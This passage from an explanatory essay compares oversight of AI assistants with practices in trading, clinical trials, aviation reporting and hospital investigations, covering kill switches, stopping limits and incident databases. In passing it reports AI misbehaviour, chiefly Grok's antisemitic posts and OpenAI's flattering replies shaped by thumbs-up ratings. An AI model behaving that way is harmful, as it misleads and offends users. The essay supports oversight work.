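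xAI's account of Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 describes a similar mechanism. Retired material had stayed where live software could reach it, and a change elsewhere brought it back into use. Knight's attempted repair adds a warning about rollbacks. Returning to an earlier version is safe only if the team knows what else that version will switch on, so when the harm is fast the team should disconnect first and diagnose afterwards.

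But a broker can stop its machines more precisely than xAI could have. A program can count shares and dollars, so it can detect within a second that it has bought more than the customer wanted. A classifier can only estimate whether a reply is hateful, and it will raise some false alarms and miss some hateful replies. For assistants, the nearest equivalent is a limit on tool use. If Harbour Line's assistant could issue refunds, the software could halt it as soon as it issued more refunds than customers had requested or exceeded the finance office's daily limit. The text of its replies would still need slower checks.

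Knight's case is weaker evidence that rules on such controls work. The SEC had required these limits since 2011, and Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met the rule. Its chief executive had signed a certificate five months before the failure, though because of a drafting error it confirmed only that "processes" existed. Nobody had asked what would happen if the router itself went wrong, and when the SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, it criticised the firm for mostly listing its existing controls and confirming that they functioned.

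Knight had already had a similar, smaller failure in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it didn't consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders too.

### When a clinical trial should stop

Medical researchers face a slower version of the problem. One death in a drug trial may be unrelated to the drug, but many patients may die before the evidence is certain. Large trials therefore often have a data monitoring committee, a small group of doctors and statisticians from outside the sponsoring company or institute.

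The patients, their doctors and the sponsor usually don't know who is receiving the drug. A separate statistician compares the groups in a report, which the committee discusses in private at intervals set before the trial. The committee then recommends that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial. The sponsor makes the final decision, but ignoring the committee would be hard to justify to ethics boards and regulators.

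The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is a famous example. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, since people with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. In April 1989 the trial's monitoring board recommended stopping two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. They did suppress the irregular beats, but 56 of the 730 patients taking them had died, compared with 22 of 725 on a placebo. The usual measure of success had improved while the drugs were killing people. (The thumbs-up ratings that misled OpenAI in April 2025 failed in a milder way.)

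The committee can't run an ordinary statistical test at every meeting. If a drug does nothing and the committee stops the trial whenever the difference between the groups is significant at the 5% level, each additional test raises the probability that it will stop the trial because of a random difference.

| Equally spaced looks at the data | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
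| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

Five tests on separate data would give a false alarm 23% of the time. Five looks at one trial give a false alarm less often because each look includes all the patients from earlier looks, so the results tend to agree.

Statisticians deal with this by fixing stricter limits before the trial begins. In 1977 Stuart Pocock proposed using the same strict limit at every look. Two years later Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a limit that starts extremely strict and relaxes until the last look is almost an ordinary test. With five looks, Pocock's method requires a difference of 2.41 standard errors each time, compared with 1.96 for a single test. O'Brien and Fleming's limits are 4.56, 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and 2.04. Both methods keep the total risk of a false alarm at 5%.

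Harbour Line could use the same limits in a gradual rollout. Suppose that each week for five weeks it grades 1,000 conversations with the old prompt and 1,000 with the new one, then checks the running totals, and that 2% of the old prompt's replies are bad. The table gives the number of bad replies from the new prompt that would show it to be worse.

| Rule | After week 1 (old prompt: 20) | After week 5 (old prompt: 100) | False alarms over five weeks |
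|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test every week | 35 | 130 | 14% |
| Pocock | 39 | 137 | 5% |
| O'Brien and Fleming | 60 | 131 | 5% |

Under O'Brien and Fleming's rule, the new prompt could give two and a half times as many bad replies as the old one in the first week without reaching the limit. That makes the rule far too lax for protecting passengers, but it suits a team deciding whether to announce early that a new prompt is better. Trials often use different limits for these two decisions and require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit.

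Pausing an assistant is also easier to reverse than stopping a trial. A trial that stops early rarely restarts, and its result may influence treatment for years. Harbour Line can pause a prompt on Monday and restore it on Tuesday, so it can reasonably pause on suspicion alone, as its written triggers allow. It needs the strict limits for conclusions it won't revisit, such as releasing the prompt to everyone or declaring that a repair worked.

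Early good results deserve particular caution. In a 2010 study, Dirk Bassler and colleagues compared 91 trials stopped early because the treatment seemed to work with 424 similar trials that ran to the end. If a treatment cut a risk by 20% in the completed trials, it would typically appear to cut it by about 43% in those stopped early. This happens because researchers stop trials when the results look best, which is partly due to luck.

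A company that could check a trial's running results 20 times and stop whenever it liked them would declare a worthless change a significant improvement about one time in eight, without falsifying any data. This is one reason to keep the sponsor away from those results. An independent committee can also contradict the sponsor. In March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its Covid vaccine was 79% effective in an American trial. Within a day the trial's monitoring board objected that the company might have used outdated information, and AstraZeneca soon published a figure of 76%.

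Nobody has randomly assigned trials to have a committee or not, so the case for committees rests on examples like these and on the mathematics. Some conditions are better for assistants than in medicine, because a company can assign users to versions at random and collect more conversations in a day than most trials collect patients in years. But it usually lacks an outcome as clear as death and a person with no stake in the launch. The person is easier to find. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, point out that outside evaluators of AI models may have conflicts of interest when the companies they evaluate pay them. Trial sponsors generally pay committee members too, so payment alone doesn't rule out independence, but the fee mustn't depend on the result. At Harbour Line, a bookkeeper who has nothing to do with the assistant could hold the weekly figures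 and tell the team only whether they had crossed a limit.

### Confidential reports from pilots

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own crews, but it had no established way to warn TWA's pilots.

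The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, grew out of that accident. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew use it to report mistakes and near misses. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for the system, but NASA runs it because pilots had been reluctant to confess to the agency that licenses and punishes them.

A pilot who has flown at the wrong altitude sends NASA a description of what happened. Analysts read it, phone the pilot if they need more detail, and alert the FAA or others if the hazard is urgent. They then return the strip of the form with the pilot's name on it, stamped with the date, and remove other identifying details before the report goes into a public database. If the FAA later learns of the error another way, the stamped strip can save the pilot from a fine or suspension. This protection applies only if the error was unintentional,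 the pilot sent the report within ten days, and no crime or accident occurred.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System is good at collecting reports, with around 100,000 a year recently, but its effect on deaths is much harder to establish. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok, 2025) credits it with contributing to a 95% fall in commercial aviation fatalities over two decades. But the system was already more than 20 years old when that period began, and airlines also improved their training, cockpit warnings and analysis of flight data over the same years, so nobody can separate the effect of the reports from the rest. NASA also warns that the reports can't be used to calculate how often an error occurs, because people choose what to send.

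Incident reporting for AI assistants most lacks protection for the people who report. The FAA can take away a pilot's licence, so it can encourage candid reports by offering to protect it. An engineer who approved a bad prompt has no licence, and fears the employer, customers and newspapers more than any regulator. A law could protect such reports, but someone would also have to set up a neutral body to receive them.

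Anonymity is difficult too. The United States has hundreds of thousands of licensed pilots, but very few companies run a chatbot with half a billion users, so a report from one of them would identify it. Gupta and colleagues propose a database of AI failures in financial markets that would hide firms' identities partly by leaving out dates and times. They tested it only on invented incidents. Other firms could learn much less from a description of Knight's failure that left out the 8.01 email, the 9.30 opening and the 45 minutes. Confidential reporting looks more promising for small deployers. Thousands of them run similar assistants on the same few models, so a report that "a retailer's assistant invented a refund deadline after Tuesday's model update" would help the others without revealing which one sent it.

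Reports depend on someone noticing a mistake, so airlines also use line operations safety audits, in which trained observers sit in the cockpit on ordinary flights and record errors that the crew may not have noticed. The equivalent for an AI assistant is to read randomly chosen conversations, which requires no neutral agency or change in the law.

### Investigators who work for nobody involved

After a plane crash in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), not the airline, is responsible for explaining what happened. It sends its own investigators, who can demand documents, recordings and wreckage. The manufacturer and the airline contribute technical experts, but not their lawyers. The board publishes its conclusion about the probable cause, which American law keeps out of lawsuits for damages. It then makes recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration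 (FAA), a separate agency, which must respond and decides whether to turn them into rules. Separating the two jobs leaves the investigators free to criticise the regulator.

The AI Incident Database was inspired by aviation but relies on news reports instead of investigators. Critics cited by Richards and colleagues complain that these reports rarely contain enough technical detail for another developer to avoid the same mistake. Companies have seldom supplied the missing detail. Only 5.8% of the incidents added since the editors began recording responses have one.

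In 2018 a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian for the first time, and the aftermath suggests what official investigators would add to our knowledge of AI incidents. Because this was a transport accident, investigators published detailed reports, and a 2022 study used public documents to identify 24 sources of risk, including organisational and cultural ones. Most chatbot incidents leave too little on the public record for a comparable study. In Moffatt's case against Air Canada, for example, even the type of chatbot remained unknown.

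Finance shows that even powerful investigators need to publish what they find. Gupta and colleagues explain that financial firms report AI failures to their regulators in confidence, and the reports rarely become public. When they searched the main AI incident databases in December 2024, they couldn't find several algorithmic trading incidents that news outlets or regulators had already made public. The SEC's order on Knight is still useful to engineers a decade later because the agency published it in full.

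### What happened when hospitals copied the idea

Since the late 1990s, American hospitals have tried to borrow this kind of learning by using root cause analysis after serious harm to patients, with mixed results. A hospital team interviews the staff, works backwards from the injury through the events and conditions that led to it, and recommends changes. In principle, if a nurse picked up the wrong syringe, the team would look beyond the nurse's mistake to the two identical labels on the shelf.

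In practice, hospital teams often end up recommending that the nurse be more careful. A 2017 study by Kathryn Kellogg and colleagues reviewed 302 root cause analyses from eight years at one American academic medical institution. Only 106 proposed solutions. The most common of their 731 solutions were training (20%), process changes (just under 20%) and reminders of existing policy (15%). The same kinds of event recurred despite repeated analyses.

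Retraining is a weak remedy for drug errors, though it is cheap, quick and acceptable to management. The nurse who made the error usually knew the right drug already, and the next person on the shift will not have attended the course. Patient safety specialists therefore rank remedies by how little they rely on people's memory and attention. The examples for assistants in the table extend their ranking.

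| Strength | In a hospital | For an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Retraining, a new policy, a warning label, a double check | Another line in the prompt, a reminder to approvers |
| Intermediate | A checklist, better software, fewer interruptions | A test case that blocks the release if it fails |
| Stronger | A connector that won't fit the wrong tube, removing a dangerous drug from the ward | A dose that comes from a checked table and not from the model |

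By this standard, a new line in a prompt is as weak as a memo to staff. Marlow Pharmacy's repair was strong because the software displayed the dose itself. The double check that the SEC thought could have saved Knight is in the weakest category, and deleting Power Peg in 2003 would have been much more reliable.

The ranking rests more on engineering sense than on experiments, but one programme supports it. Hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs used their analyses of suicides on psychiatric wards to write a checklist of physical hazards, and staff then removed or replaced dangerous fittings. In 2012, Bradley Watts and colleagues reported that suicides on these wards fell from 2.64 to 0.87 per 100,000 admissions after the checklist was introduced. The numbers were small, and the study had no comparison group, so other improvements may have contributed. Still, both this programme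 and the repeated training at Kellogg's hospital began with root cause analysis, and the programme has a far better record.

The hospitals also left out much of what makes air accident investigation credible. Their teams work for the hospital they are investigating and seldom share their findings with other hospitals. They also have only weeks to finish, while the NTSB may take a year or more. An AI company that investigates itself and publishes nothing is following the hospital model, even if it calls the result a blameless postmortem.

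### Do the analogies break down?

The most obvious objection to learning from these fields is that assistants change too fast. A drug stays the same throughout its trial, and an aircraft model may fly for 40 years, so it is worth spending a year finding out why one crashed. A company would have withdrawn a chatbot's model before a year-long investigation finished.

Changes to an AI system are a serious problem for clinical trial methods, which need a fixed treatment. A five-week comparison of two prompts means little if the provider replaces the model in week three, so a company has to keep everything else fixed during the test or accept a shorter, weaker one. Such changes matter much less for lessons about procedure. An engineer who had read about Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003, would still have had good reason to delete Grok's old instructions in 2025.

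Harm is also harder to define for AI assistants. It's clear whether a plane crashed or a patient died, but people disagree about whether an assistant was biased, manipulative or merely blunt. Richards and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database doesn't define harm strictly and asks only for a "plausible argument" that it occurred. A stopping limit only works if the committee can agree on what to count.

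This objection overstates how clear-cut medical outcomes are. Doctors disagree about causes of death and the severity of side effects, so in many trials researchers write definitions in advance and a panel classifies the doubtful cases without knowing who received the drug. The same method could work for an assistant. Two clerks can decide whether it gave the wrong refund deadline, and clinicians can usually agree on whether its reply to a suicidal user should have included a crisis line. The objection mostly holds for political bias, because the verdict would depend on who chose the panel.

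The hardest problem is that AI assistants have no shared regulator. FINRA can fine any broker, and the FAA can ground any airline. Ferry companies, pharmacies, charities and city governments all run assistants, but they answer to different authorities or to none, and the model may come from another country. Ortega proposes giving one US government agency the power to examine a frontier model after an incident and require all relevant developers to fix the weakness it finds, much as the NTSB and the FAA together do in aviation.

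He justifies this by comparing worst cases. The deadliest aviation accident, a collision of two airliners on Tenerife in 1977, killed 583 people, and he argues that future AI systems could contribute to disasters that kill thousands. Similar stakes are a good reason to give an agency similar powers, but they don't show that the same methods will find the cause. The proposal also covers only extreme threats to national security, so it would not help Harbour Line's passengers.

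Even a well-funded agency would depend on the companies it supervised. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI models in use and found that 15 already have a technical basis in commercial products. But this readiness depends on the deployer's cooperation. None of the 20 was adequate against a deployer with a state's resources, which might, for example, lie about which model it was running.

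Small deployers can start sharing what goes wrong without waiting for a regulator. United's 1974 warning would have been useful to TWA whether or not the law required United to share it. A trade association of ferry companies could collect its members' near misses, remove the names and send out a page every month for the cost of a part-time editor. The association couldn't make a model's provider explain a fault, and members with the most to hide might never report anything. But if three members reported wrong refund deadlines in the same week, the others would know to test their own assistants for the same error.
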